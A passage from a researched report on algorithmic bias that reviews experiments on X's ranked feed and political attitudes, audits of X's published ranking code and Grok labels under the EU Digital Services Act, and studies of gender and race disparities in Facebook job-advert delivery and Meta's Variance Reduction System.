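Neither of these studies measured whether the ranked feed changes anyone's opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment on this in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, and reported it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned active US users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, and a language model, Llama 3, classified those posts.

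| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Difference in points, adjusted for user and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +2.9 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +1.0 |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +5.9 |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | −15.5 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +9.1 |

The ranked feed favoured conservative posts, but liberal posts were still about twice as common in both feeds, probably because 46% of the sample were Democrats and 21% were Republicans. The largest change was in posts from news outlets, which fell by more than half.

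Among the 1,206 participants who had used the chronological feed before the experiment, those who switched to the ranked feed moved to the right on several issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. They also gave more priority to issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. The combined shift across all the policy and news questions was small, at 0.12 standard deviations.

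For the other 3,759, who had used the ranked feed before, switching it off had no detectable effect on these views. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

Gauthier and colleagues think that the ranked feed has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. Participants who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists, and those accounts would stay in their feeds if they switched back. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

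The two groups may also have differed from the start, because the chronological feed wasn't the default and its users had chosen it. They were slightly older and more educated and used X more for hard news. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for such traits, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could explain part of it. The shift also came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

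In experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, switching to a chronological feed considerably changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Related studies found that posts from like-minded sources and reshared posts had no detectable effect on opinions either.

The X experiment suggests why the 2020 Meta study found no effect on opinions. Meta's users already had the ranked feed, so the study tested only switching it off, which did not change opinions on X either. Whether switching it on would have changed opinions on Facebook is unknown. The platforms also differ in how political they are and in what their owners want, so the result for X may not apply to Facebook.

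Leaving a platform may have more effect than changing its feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In a second experiment, in 2020, deactivation reduced self-reported votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

### Explanations for the skew

Musk cannot have caused the skew that Huszár and colleagues measured, because their data come from 2020. The cause must be something in the older system or in how people used it. Musk could still have added to the skew later.

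The most active users might lean right or react more to right-wing posts. This idea is largely untested, because none of these studies measured how much of the training data came from each side. During the 2024 election, researchers ran 120 sock puppets on X and found a right-leaning bias even in the default feeds of new accounts. A new account has no history, so its feed must reflect other people's behaviour or the platform's settings rather than the viewer's own habits.

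The ranked feed may favour right-leaning accounts partly because of what they post. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reanalysed the feeds that Milli's team had collected, comparing how many participants saw each account in the two feeds. Right-leaning accounts gained exposure in the ranked feed. They also posted more "agitating" tweets, which stir up conflict. On average, these made up 30% of a right-leaning account's tweets, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Right-leaning accounts' gain relative to neutral ones disappeared once the researchers controlled for agitating tweets, attention from Musk, verification and other account features.

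This is the best evidence that the feed rewarded behaviour rather than politics, but it has gaps. Left-leaning accounts still lost exposure relative to neutral ones after the same adjustments, so the difference between left and right did not vanish. A language model identified the agitating tweets, and only one researcher checked its labels, on 200 tweets. Controlling for Musk's attention is also questionable. He replied to or retweeted 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice the number expected by chance, and 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half the number expected. If his attention raised an account's reach, adjusting for it removes part of a political advantage from the result.

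The way the feed counts engagement could produce a skew even if nobody intended one. In the same analysis, accounts that often posted external links lost exposure, perhaps because X wants to keep people on the site. News outlets depend on links, and posts from liberal outlets were more than twice as common as posts from conservative ones in the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded. Showing less news overall would therefore remove more posts from liberal outlets than from conservative ones.

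The demotion of news explains some of the skew, according to a rough calculation from their figures that assumes they counted posts from liberal outlets among the liberal posts. Without news outlets, liberal posts rise from 23.5% of the chronological feed to 29.3% of the ranked one, and conservative posts from 11.4% to 15.8%. Liberal posts then gain more in percentage points (5.8 against 4.4), but conservative posts still gain more in proportion (39% against 25%), so how much of the skew the demotion explains depends on which measure is used.

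The ranked feed adds posts from accounts that people don't follow, which could also shift the balance. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the ranked one. Democrats follow few conservatives, so adding these posts would tend to raise that share even if the model didn't favor conservative posts. But it should have lowered the share among Republicans and independents, whose chronological feeds were already 52.4% conservative. Their share rose slightly to 54.2%, so the added posts alone probably don't explain the skew.

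Finally, the owner, Musk, may have changed the system deliberately. His account reached 94 of 376 participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. Because it was the most followed account in the sample, the model may have learned from ordinary engagement to promote it, but a manual boost would look the same in these counts.

The published code contains some deliberate choices. Bekavac and Mayer found that in 2023 it multiplied the scores of authors who paid for verification, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Yet in the data from February 2023, a month before the code was first released, paid verification made no measurable difference to an account's exposure. The code also had a label called "author_is_republican", which attracted much attention, but Fortune (2023) reported that nothing in the release showed how Twitter used it. *Rabble-Rousers in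 the New King's Court* suggests that such labels were probably for testing and monitoring.

### Why an experiment on the whole feed cannot settle it

Switching feeds changes the candidate posts, the model's predictions, the weights and any adjustments by the owner at once, so even a randomised experiment measures only their combined effect.

Two invented posts, one conservative and one liberal, each have a 10% chance of a like and are scored with the 2023 ratio of 27 to 1.

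| What differs | Conservative post | Liberal post |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a reply is 1% against 0.5% | 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 | 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 |
| Same predictions, but the owner multiplies conservative scores by 1.57 | 0.235 × 1.57 = 0.37 | 0.235 |

Both systems produce the same ranking, so users would see the same feed and an experiment would find the same effect on their opinions. The extra replies in the first row could come from unusually active users or from a more provocative post.

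The effect of the weights also cannot be neatly separated from the effect of the replies. If a reply counted the same as a like, the scores in the first row would be nearly equal, at 0.11 and 0.105. The large gap depends on both the difference in replies and the heavy weight on them, so there is no single correct way to divide it between the two causes.

Smaller experiments can better isolate the effect of one kind of post. In one that Gauthier and colleagues describe, outsiders used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down within X's feed, which changed how people felt about the other party. The experiment shows how such posts affect readers, but not why X's model ranks them where it does.

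To find out what causes the skew, X would have to change one part at a time. It could retrain the model so that every user counts equally, which would test whether heavy users cause the skew. It could also keep the model and either lower the weight on replies or remove any manual boosts, measuring how much the skew shrinks after each change. Outsiders could try some of this with the 2026 release, since X says they can run its ranking model. To test the influence of heavy users, they would also need the behaviour records X used to train the model.

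## What X's published code and EU data access let outsiders check

Most audits infer how a feed works from what it shows. Outsiders can examine X more directly, because anyone can read the code the company has published and researchers can request unpublished data under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA).

When Twitter first released code in March 2023, Elon Musk said that it would let people "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer tested how far the September 2025 release allows this. It has about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read from start to finish, so they worked backwards from the code that assembles a user's finished timeline. They traced each decision to the components and data behind it, until they either found its source in the published code or reached something that the release did not include.

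They also checked whether the timeline still used each piece of code. X had left parts of its 2023 system in place, including references to 36 settings that the 2025 release doesn't define. Those settings include the old system's 17 engagement weights. An auditor who skipped this check could easily report on mechanisms that the timeline no longer uses.

Bekavac and Mayer sorted the components into four grades:

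| Grade | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the settings X uses | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| Interface only | A request to an unpublished service, and the kind of answer it returns | The component that attaches labels from Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI |
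| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra chances to be shown |

### One reply on its way to the feed

Suppose a user who pays for a blue checkmark writes a reply, and X considers showing it to someone who doesn't follow that user.

The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Around 35 sources can supply posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, but unpublished settings determine which sources run and how many posts each supplies. The reply then has to pass a few rules that anyone can check. For example, it must be less than 48 hours old, and the viewer must not have seen it before.

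Next, the system attaches information to the reply, including the author's paid status, a score for how well the post fits the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. All of this information and the predictions of the ranking model, Navi, come from services outside the release. Navi estimates the chances of 15 kinds of engagement. An auditor can see some of what goes into Navi and what comes out, but not how it produces its predictions.

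The system adds up the weighted predictions, then lowers the total if the viewer doesn't follow the post's author and lowers it again if the post is a reply. By default, each reduction multiplies the score by 0.75, so a reply from an author the viewer doesn't follow would drop from 0.40 to 0.225 (0.40 × 0.75 × 0.75). X can override these defaults without changing the code.

Finally, four filters can remove the reply if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The system mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and other items, including a video carousel whose code X has not released.

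### The gaps that matter for bias

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where running code depends on something the release doesn't contain. These are the ones that bear most directly on bias:

| Missing from the release | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The ranking model and what it learned in training | How it scores posts, and how much paid status and Grok's labels count |
| The values of the 30 ranking weights | Which kinds of engagement the feed rewards |
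| Grok's prompts and the model that produces the labels | How a post gets a label |
| The full definitions of the labels | What X means by a political inclination, for instance |
| The on/off settings | Which components run at all |

All 30 weights have a default value of zero. Anyone who ran the scoring formula with the released settings would get

$$s(c) = \sum_{j} 0 \times p_j(c) = 0$$

for every post, whatever the model predicted. The release therefore can't reproduce the order of a single feed, which falls well short of what Musk described.

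The missing model is a bigger obstacle than the missing weights. The 2023 code multiplied paying authors' scores. The 2025 pipeline has no such multiplier, but it still passes an author's paid status to the ranking model, which may have learned to raise or lower scores based on it. To find out, outsiders would need the model so they could score the same posts with paid status switched on and off, as in a matched-pair test.

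A political preference learned from engagement records would not be visible in the code either, so the audit can't explain why experiments and tests with sock puppet accounts found that the feed tilted to the right. X also left out the training data, so outsiders can't check whose likes and replies the model learned from.

The published moderation code has similar gaps. The release includes training code for an abuse classifier from 2023 and the names of its eight labels, but not the posts it was trained on or how they were labelled. No pipeline in the release uses that classifier any more. Grok now supplies some of the moderation judgements, and its labels are harder to inspect.

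### Grok's labels

When X switches on the Grok layer, the layer attaches 13 pieces of information to each post, including labels for spam and low quality and a score for "slop". X does not define these terms anywhere in the release, and the code receives Grok's output and acts on it.

A spam filter that applies the same rule to every post can still remove more harmless posts in one dialect than another if it relies on Grok's labels. In a hypothetical case, Grok wrongly labels as spam 1% of harmless posts in mainstream English and 5% of those in African American English. Out of 10,000 harmless posts in each, the filter would remove 100 in mainstream English and 500 in African American English. An auditor who read only the filter's code would not see this disparity.

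Outsiders can't learn much from a label's name. Bekavac and Mayer cite the example of Meta's AI agent Muse, which received a list of blocked web addresses under the heading "safety blocklist". According to files that a third party posted online, the list included the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

Publishing Grok's prompts would help auditors, but they would also need the labels X has stored. X stores one set of labels per post and uses it for every decision about that post. A language model can answer the same question differently on different days, so an auditor who ran Grok again might get different labels.

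The most sensitive label gives a post's political inclination, with values that include left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is "used only for metrics tracking" and doesn't affect recommendations. The rest of the release is consistent with this, as Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input that uses the label.

The code uses the label to count posts. For each request, it can record how many left, right and neutral posts it served, together with the viewer's user ID, although this logging is off by default. A company might well want such counts to check its feed for political skew. The same records would also reveal something about a viewer's political interests, and the DSA bans advertising based on profiles of people's political opinions. The release doesn't show whether X has switched the logging on. It gives no evidence that unpublished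 systems use the counts for advertising or training, but it doesn't rule that out.

Twitter has removed code of this kind before. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* recounts that in 2023, soon after the first release, Twitter deleted a component that measured how often the feed served posts from particular groups of users. Outsiders could not tell from the deletion whether Twitter had also stopped measuring this internally.

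Outsiders can't confirm that X runs any of the code it has published. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantial updates to the repository since its first release. Their findings describe the 2025 repository, and X had released a different system by the time they published in November 2026.

### The 2026 releases

In January 2026 X published the code for a rewritten feed in a separate repository. PPC Land (2026) reported that Musk promised a new version every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. That schedule would have produced four more versions by mid-May, but the documentation for the 15 May release lists none between January and that date.

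The new system ranks posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. xAI writes in the code's documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Earlier models received many measurements chosen by engineers, such as an account's reputation score. The transformer instead learns from the sequence of posts a user has liked, replied to or shared. A few hand-written rules remain, such as one that lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author.

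Removing hand-made features does not remove bias, and it leaves less for a code audit to find. The 2023 code explicitly favoured paying authors. If the transformer learned the same preference, it would be spread across the model's weights. Leibniz-HBI doubted that publishing part of the code would bring clarity, partly because Grok's role in ranking posts was unclear.

Auditors of such a system would learn more by testing the model than by reading the code around it. The January release gave them nothing to test, because X left out the trained model and the training data. The May release, according to its documentation, includes a small trained model of about 3 gigabytes and a program to run it. The design suits matched-pair tests because candidate posts can't influence each other's scores, so an auditor could change one post or one item in a user's history without disturbing the rest.

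The published code may not be complete enough for outsiders to check how X ranks posts. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, software developer Mehmet Aras reports that the ranking model's folder in his copy held only a documentation file. Either his copy was incomplete or X had not published everything it described. The program that assembles the feed would not compile because 16 of its files depended on a module that X had left out. Grok's prompts were also missing.

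Aras also found a step that guesses the viewer's gender and attaches the guess, with a confidence score, to the feed request. For older accounts, the step only reuses a saved guess. The code doesn't show what X ultimately does with this information.

Even a complete copy of the small model has only two layers and may not behave like the full model X uses. If auditors found bias in the small model, they would have reason to examine the full one, but finding none would not show that the full model is unbiased. X published ranking weights in August 2026, but it has not released the engagement records that outsiders would need to retrain the model.

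### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA could in principle fill some of these gaps. Under its strictest rules, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* lists harm to non-discrimination, freedom of expression and civic discourse among these risks. The law names the design of recommender systems as a factor in them. A ranking model that favours one party, or a moderation model that removes too many of a minority's posts, would plausibly count as a systemic risk.

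The platforms assess themselves, then pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) cites a warning from earlier research that these auditors' independence remains unclear. Neither duty requires platforms to publish their training data.

Regulators have stronger powers and can order a platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender system. In November 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok over the "rabbit hole" effect of its feed, rather than unequal treatment of groups (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

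The Irish media regulator's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains two ways researchers can get platform data. For data that is already public, such as posts, they apply directly to the platform. For anything else, they need a national regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers" and send the platform a formal request on their behalf. The platform can ask the regulator to amend the request, and the two can go to mediation.

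Attribution depends on the second route. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* lists personalised recommendation histories and internal documents as examples of what researchers could obtain. The law doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that rules code out. Researchers who request training data or annotators' labels would have to show that they need them to study a systemic risk.

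### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first test of how these duties work when a platform resists. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) lists three breaches: a misleading blue checkmark, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking public data. None concerned how X ranks posts, so full compliance would still not give researchers the ranking model or the records behind it.

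Researchers need public data to measure disparities. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access, screen their applications faster and stop prohibiting them from scraping public posts. X has six months to carry out the plan, after which it will face an external audit. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

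Other platforms have also resisted sharing data. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites evaluations that found platforms delayed or refused requests for public data.

### Requests for non-public data so far

The European Commission adopted the detailed rules for vetted researchers in July 2025, and the application portal opened on 28 October. One team applied for TikTok data that day. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator rejected the application for failing five of seven criteria. The team explains in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) that the regulator wanted more proof of their status as researchers, their independence from commercial interests and the security of their data handling.

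These were faults in the application, and TikTok had not yet had to respond. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) had predicted that the first requests would be slow, because researchers, regulators and platforms have different expectations and use different language.

In May 2026 regulators were still meeting the platforms to "facilitate the launch of the first requests", according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Irish regulator matters most because X, Meta and TikTok all have their EU headquarters in Ireland. Around mid-year, the law firm Matheson still expected the regulator's first formal request to a platform to come later (*Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*). There is no public sign so far that any request has produced training data, moderation labels or access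 to a model.

Applicants must also show that the data they request are necessary, but without access they may not know which data exist. The new rules require platforms to provide inventories of their data, though *Puppets or partners?* argues that the rules don't specify which categories of data a platform must make available.

A code audit can help applicants specify what data to request, which may turn out to be the main value of X's releases. An applicant who has read Bekavac and Mayer's audit can request the definition of Grok's "low quality" label, its error rates and a sample of stored labels, or the scores of matched posts with the author's paid status switched on and off. Outsiders had no comparable guide to what to request for Perspective, whose annotators Jigsaw never documented.

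### The platforms' objections

Platforms have reasons to withhold some of this. They treat ranking logic and experiments as trade secrets, and a competitor could learn a good deal from a trained model. Bekavac and Mayer accept that trade secrecy and service security limit what any large platform will disclose. They add that outsiders can't judge from the release whether a particular omission is justified.

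Published details also help people manipulate the feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute raised this risk when Twitter released its weights in 2023. An organised group, for example, could see X's current weight of −234 on a predicted report and conclude that mass-reporting an opponent's posts might be worth the effort. Spammers could use a filter's exact rules and thresholds to write posts that just pass it.

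The risk of manipulation is a much better argument against publication than against giving a few approved researchers confidential access. The case for secrecy is also weaker for the ranking weights, which X has now published, than for the model.

Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because it applies most strongly to the data that would explain a skew. Engagement records show which politicians a person likes and whom they argue with, and removing names may not hide who they are. *Beyond Disinformation* describes a conflict in EU law, where the DSA makes such data easier to obtain but the General Data Protection Regulation makes them harder to process.

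X could answer some questions without releasing individual records. It could report what share of its training examples comes from the most active tenth of users, or from people who mostly follow one party's politicians. It could also retrain the model on its own computers, using a design chosen by researchers, and give them only the resulting change in each party's amplification.

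## Job adverts ranked by predicted response on Facebook

Facebook lets anyone buy an advert and reports how many men and women saw it. Outsiders can therefore run matched-pair tests with real users by buying adverts with the same budget and target audience and comparing who sees each one. With job adverts, researchers have found large differences by gender and race that the advertisers had not requested.

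### How an auction chooses the audience

An employer decides who may see an advert, for example all adults in North Carolina, and sets a budget. Facebook decides which of those people actually see it. Each time Facebook has an advertising space to fill on someone's screen, it runs an auction among the adverts aimed at that person. The advert with the highest total value wins, as Imana, Shen and colleagues explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025):

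$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a response, and Facebook usually sets it automatically to suit the budget. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a particular person will respond, for example by clicking. The quality score rates the advert's text and pictures. As with ordinary posts, the predictions come from engagement labels, here records of how people responded to earlier adverts.

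Suppose that men have clicked on 2% of the lorry-driving adverts they saw and women on 1%, and that the model has learned this. With a bid of $1 and a quality score of 0.005, a new lorry-driving advert has a total value of 0.025 for a typical man and 0.015 for a typical woman. If the strongest rival advert is always worth 0.020, every man sees the lorry-driving advert and no woman does. In practice, the strongest rival's value varies. If it is spread evenly between 0.010 and 0.030, the advert wins 75% of the auctions for men and 25% of those for women. Men are then three times as likely as women to see the advert, although they were only twice as likely to click on earlier ones.

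The model can do this without data on anyone's gender, because the pages people follow and the adverts they have clicked on can reveal much the same thing. A woman who would like to drive a lorry gets the same low prediction as other women unless her own history sets her apart. If she never sees the advert, she can't click on it and show that the prediction was wrong.

### Adverts with the same budget and different audiences

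For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts. They ran the adverts in each comparison at the same time, with the same budget and targeting. An advert about bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% male, while the audience for one about cosmetics was more than 90% female.

Most of the difference came from the pictures. When the two adverts had blank images and no text, and differed only in their links, their audiences were 48% and 40% men. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men and women had not noticeably changed how often they clicked. Facebook therefore seemed to be predicting people's responses from the picture instead of waiting to see them.

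To test this, the researchers took five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. The copies looked like white squares on Facebook, but a computer could still read the image data. When the audience was all US adults, the people reached were about 60% men for the "male" pictures and about 45% men for the "female" ones, whether the pictures were visible or transparent. Viewers had no reason to respond differently to identical white squares, so Facebook's software must have classified the images automatically.

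This is strong evidence that the disparity came from an automated prediction, but it does not show how the software learned that prediction. Facebook said it used past responses to decide who would find an advert relevant, so records of those responses are the likely source. Ali and colleagues could not examine the records or retrain the model.

The team then advertised 11 kinds of job, with five different pictures for each. Facebook doesn't report the race of an advert's audience, so the team used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience of about 900,000 white voters from one set of regions and about 890,000 Black voters from another. They could then estimate each viewer's race from the region where they saw the advert. About 10% of views came from outside these regions.

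Adverts for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. Janitor adverts reached an audience that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. Across housing adverts, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to 72%, with little difference by gender.

An uneven audience for one advert proves little, because more Black voters than white ones might have Facebook accounts or be online that day. The evidence comes from differences between the audiences of adverts that ran side by side. Ali and colleagues also note that they tested only their own adverts, so another lumber company's advert might reach a different audience. Each job advert had its own wording, pictures and link, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

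### Employers with similar jobs and different workforces

Facebook could defend the lumber result by arguing that more men are qualified for the work. US law prohibits sex discrimination in job advertising but allows some preferences based on genuine requirements of the job. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes an audit designed to address this defence. The researchers advertised real vacancies at pairs of employers that wanted similar skills but had different shares of women in their workforces. If the delivery system considered only qualifications, both adverts in a pair should reach about the same proportion of women.

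Each pair of adverts ran on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with three audiences on each platform. The percentages are the shares of women in the existing workforce, or in the whole industry for the two sales jobs.

| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women | Significant gaps on Facebook | Significant gaps on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%) | Instacart (over 50%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
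| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9%) | Reeds Jewelers (62%) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, the advert from the employer with more women always reached the audience with the higher share of women. The model was reproducing differences between workforces that the job requirements could not explain. The one significant result on LinkedIn barely passed the statistical threshold. Nine tests at that threshold would produce at least one such result by chance 37% of the time.

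LinkedIn's model may still have had a smaller bias that the audit missed. In one of the delivery-driver runs, women made up 49% of the Domino's audience and 54% of the Instacart audience. This gap is in the expected direction, but with only about 450 people of known gender per advert, it would have needed to be about 6.5 points to be statistically significant. LinkedIn doesn't report gender, so Imana and colleagues inferred it from people's counties, as Ali's team had done for race. In the runs they give figures for, LinkedIn withheld the county for 31% to 44% of views.

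The researchers first asked Facebook to find people likely to apply. When they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps on Facebook shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three runs for each job. An employer that asks for likely applicants may therefore unknowingly increase the disparity, but does not create all of it.

The pairs control for qualifications but not for interest. Women may be more likely than men to click on an Instacart advert, perhaps because they know other women who work there. A model that predicted this accurately would produce the same kind of gap as one that exaggerated a stereotype. To tell which kind of model it has, Facebook could show both adverts to a random sample of users and compare the clicks with the model's predictions. Even an accurate prediction might not be a legal defence, because being likely to click on an advert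 is not a qualification for the job.

### The cost of reaching women

A disparity can also arise without biased prediction. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, intended to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. They attribute this to demand from other advertisers for younger women, which raises the price of showing them any advert. A system that tries to get the most from a budget will then show the advert to more men. According to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, a Canadian business research centre, the expensive group was women aged 25 to 34.

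Ali and colleagues note that women who saw the advert in that test clicked on it more often than men did. A model that favoured only the people most likely to click should therefore have favoured women. But competition from other adverts can skew delivery towards men even when the model makes the same prediction for both. If the advert has a total value of 0.015 for everyone, and its strongest rival is worth 0.010 in auctions for men and 0.020 in auctions for women, only men will see the advert.

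Ali's team ran the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50 and confirmed that cost affects who sees it. The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest. An employer with a small budget could therefore reach mostly men even if the model predicted everyone's responses perfectly.

However, cost can't explain the large gaps between job adverts. The adverts in each comparison ran at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so they faced the same competition. If women cost more to reach, that should push every advert towards men. An advert that appealed to everyone might win more of the expensive auctions for women, so cost could account for some modest gaps, but not for a supermarket audience that was 85% female. The test with invisible pictures and the pairs of employers also compare adverts that ran side by side, so they too rule out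 cost as the main explanation. An audit of a single advert, such as Lambrecht and Tucker's, has no such comparison and needs separate evidence about prices.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing adverts and announced a settlement the same day. The department alleged that Meta's advertising system discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. According to the department, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in the delivery of housing adverts. Meta later voluntarily extended this system, called the Variance Reduction System, to job and credit adverts.

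The system compares two sets of proportions. The first is each group's share of all the adverts that eligible users saw on Meta's platforms over the previous 30 days. The second is the group's share of the views of the advert in question. Meta calls half the sum of the differences the variance:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|\text{eligible share}_g - \text{delivered share}_g\right|$$

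If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men account for 75% of the views of a lorry-driving advert, the variance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. A quarter of the views would have to go to women instead of men to remove the disparity. To calculate the variance, Meta uses the gender stated in users' profiles and estimates of race based on surnames and postcodes.

While the advert runs, the system repeatedly measures its variance, adding random noise to protect privacy. Another learned model then raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer. This model receives the latest measurement and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's race or gender. It does not change the predictions of who will respond.

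In the lorry-driving example, doubling the bid for women would raise the advert's total value for them from 0.015 to 0.025, the same as for men. The advert would then win 75% of auctions for both groups, but it would cost more. Halving the bid for men would instead lower their value to 0.015, the same as for women. The advert would then win only 25% of auctions for both groups, and women would see it no more often than before. Either change would reduce the variance to zero.

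### What the compliance reports cover

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for the share of housing adverts that must stay within a certain variance. For adverts with at least 1,000 views, the targets are:

| | Variance of 10% or less | Variance of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 91.7% of adverts | 84.5% of adverts |
| Estimated race | 81.0% of adverts | 61.0% of adverts |

The consultancy Guidehouse checks compliance every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. For each advert, Meta supplies the number of views by group, and Guidehouse recalculates the variance and compares the totals with the targets. Because Guidehouse has no access to Meta's internal systems and runs no test adverts, it can confirm that Meta's figures meet the targets but not that they are correct.

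In their 2025 audit, Imana and colleagues describe how Meta could meet the targets without helping many people. The formula counts views rather than people, so an advert that 100 men saw once each and one woman saw 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also give small adverts the same weight as large ones. The researchers illustrated this with nearly 33,000 political adverts, assuming that housing adverts vary similarly in size. If Meta left out the largest 19% of adverts, as the 10% target for race would allow, it would leave out 79% of views. The researchers do not show that Meta does this, but they recommend separate targets for large and small adverts.

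In January 2023 the Justice Department said that court oversight of the system would last until 27 June 2026. Unless the court or the parties extended it, the oversight ended on that date.

### How well the system works for job adverts

Imana et al. (2025) ran the first independent test of the system's effect on real adverts. Meta might have rejected a housing advert that was not declared as one, so they used adverts for other things, such as hair products, golf and university courses, and ran each one twice, once declared as housing and once not. They made 36 such comparisons, half for race and half for gender.

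The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. The variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 without the system, so there was less to correct.

The researchers did not know Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the adverts with the system switched on. This partly assumes that the system works, since the adverts used to set the target are likely to be close to it. But the correction was large. The hair-product advert's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system and 43% to 44% Black with it.

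On average, adverts with the system switched on reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of the six comparisons for the hair-product advert, both groups saw it less, so some of the improvement came from showing it to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more in the other.

The correction was much weaker for job adverts. When the researchers declared the hair-product advert as employment or credit, between 55% and 60% of the people it reached were Black. Based on the midpoint of each range, the system removed only about a quarter of the disparity that it almost eliminated for housing. This test used one advert and three audiences, so it is weak evidence about job adverts in general. The result is consistent with the settlement, which set targets only for housing and left Meta free to apply looser ones to jobs.

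Imana and colleagues also split a budget equally between four campaigns aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Employers can't easily do the same, because they rarely know the race of their audience and Meta doesn't let them target job adverts by gender. Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates it already has.

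### Complaints and rulings about job adverts

Women lorry drivers have challenged Meta over the kind of disparity in the earlier example. In December 2022 the non-profit Real Women in Trucking filed a charge with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, alleging that Facebook routinely discriminates against women and older people when it decides who sees job adverts. This account comes from *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination* (2022) by Gupta Wessler, a law firm acting for the drivers, so it gives one side of the dispute.

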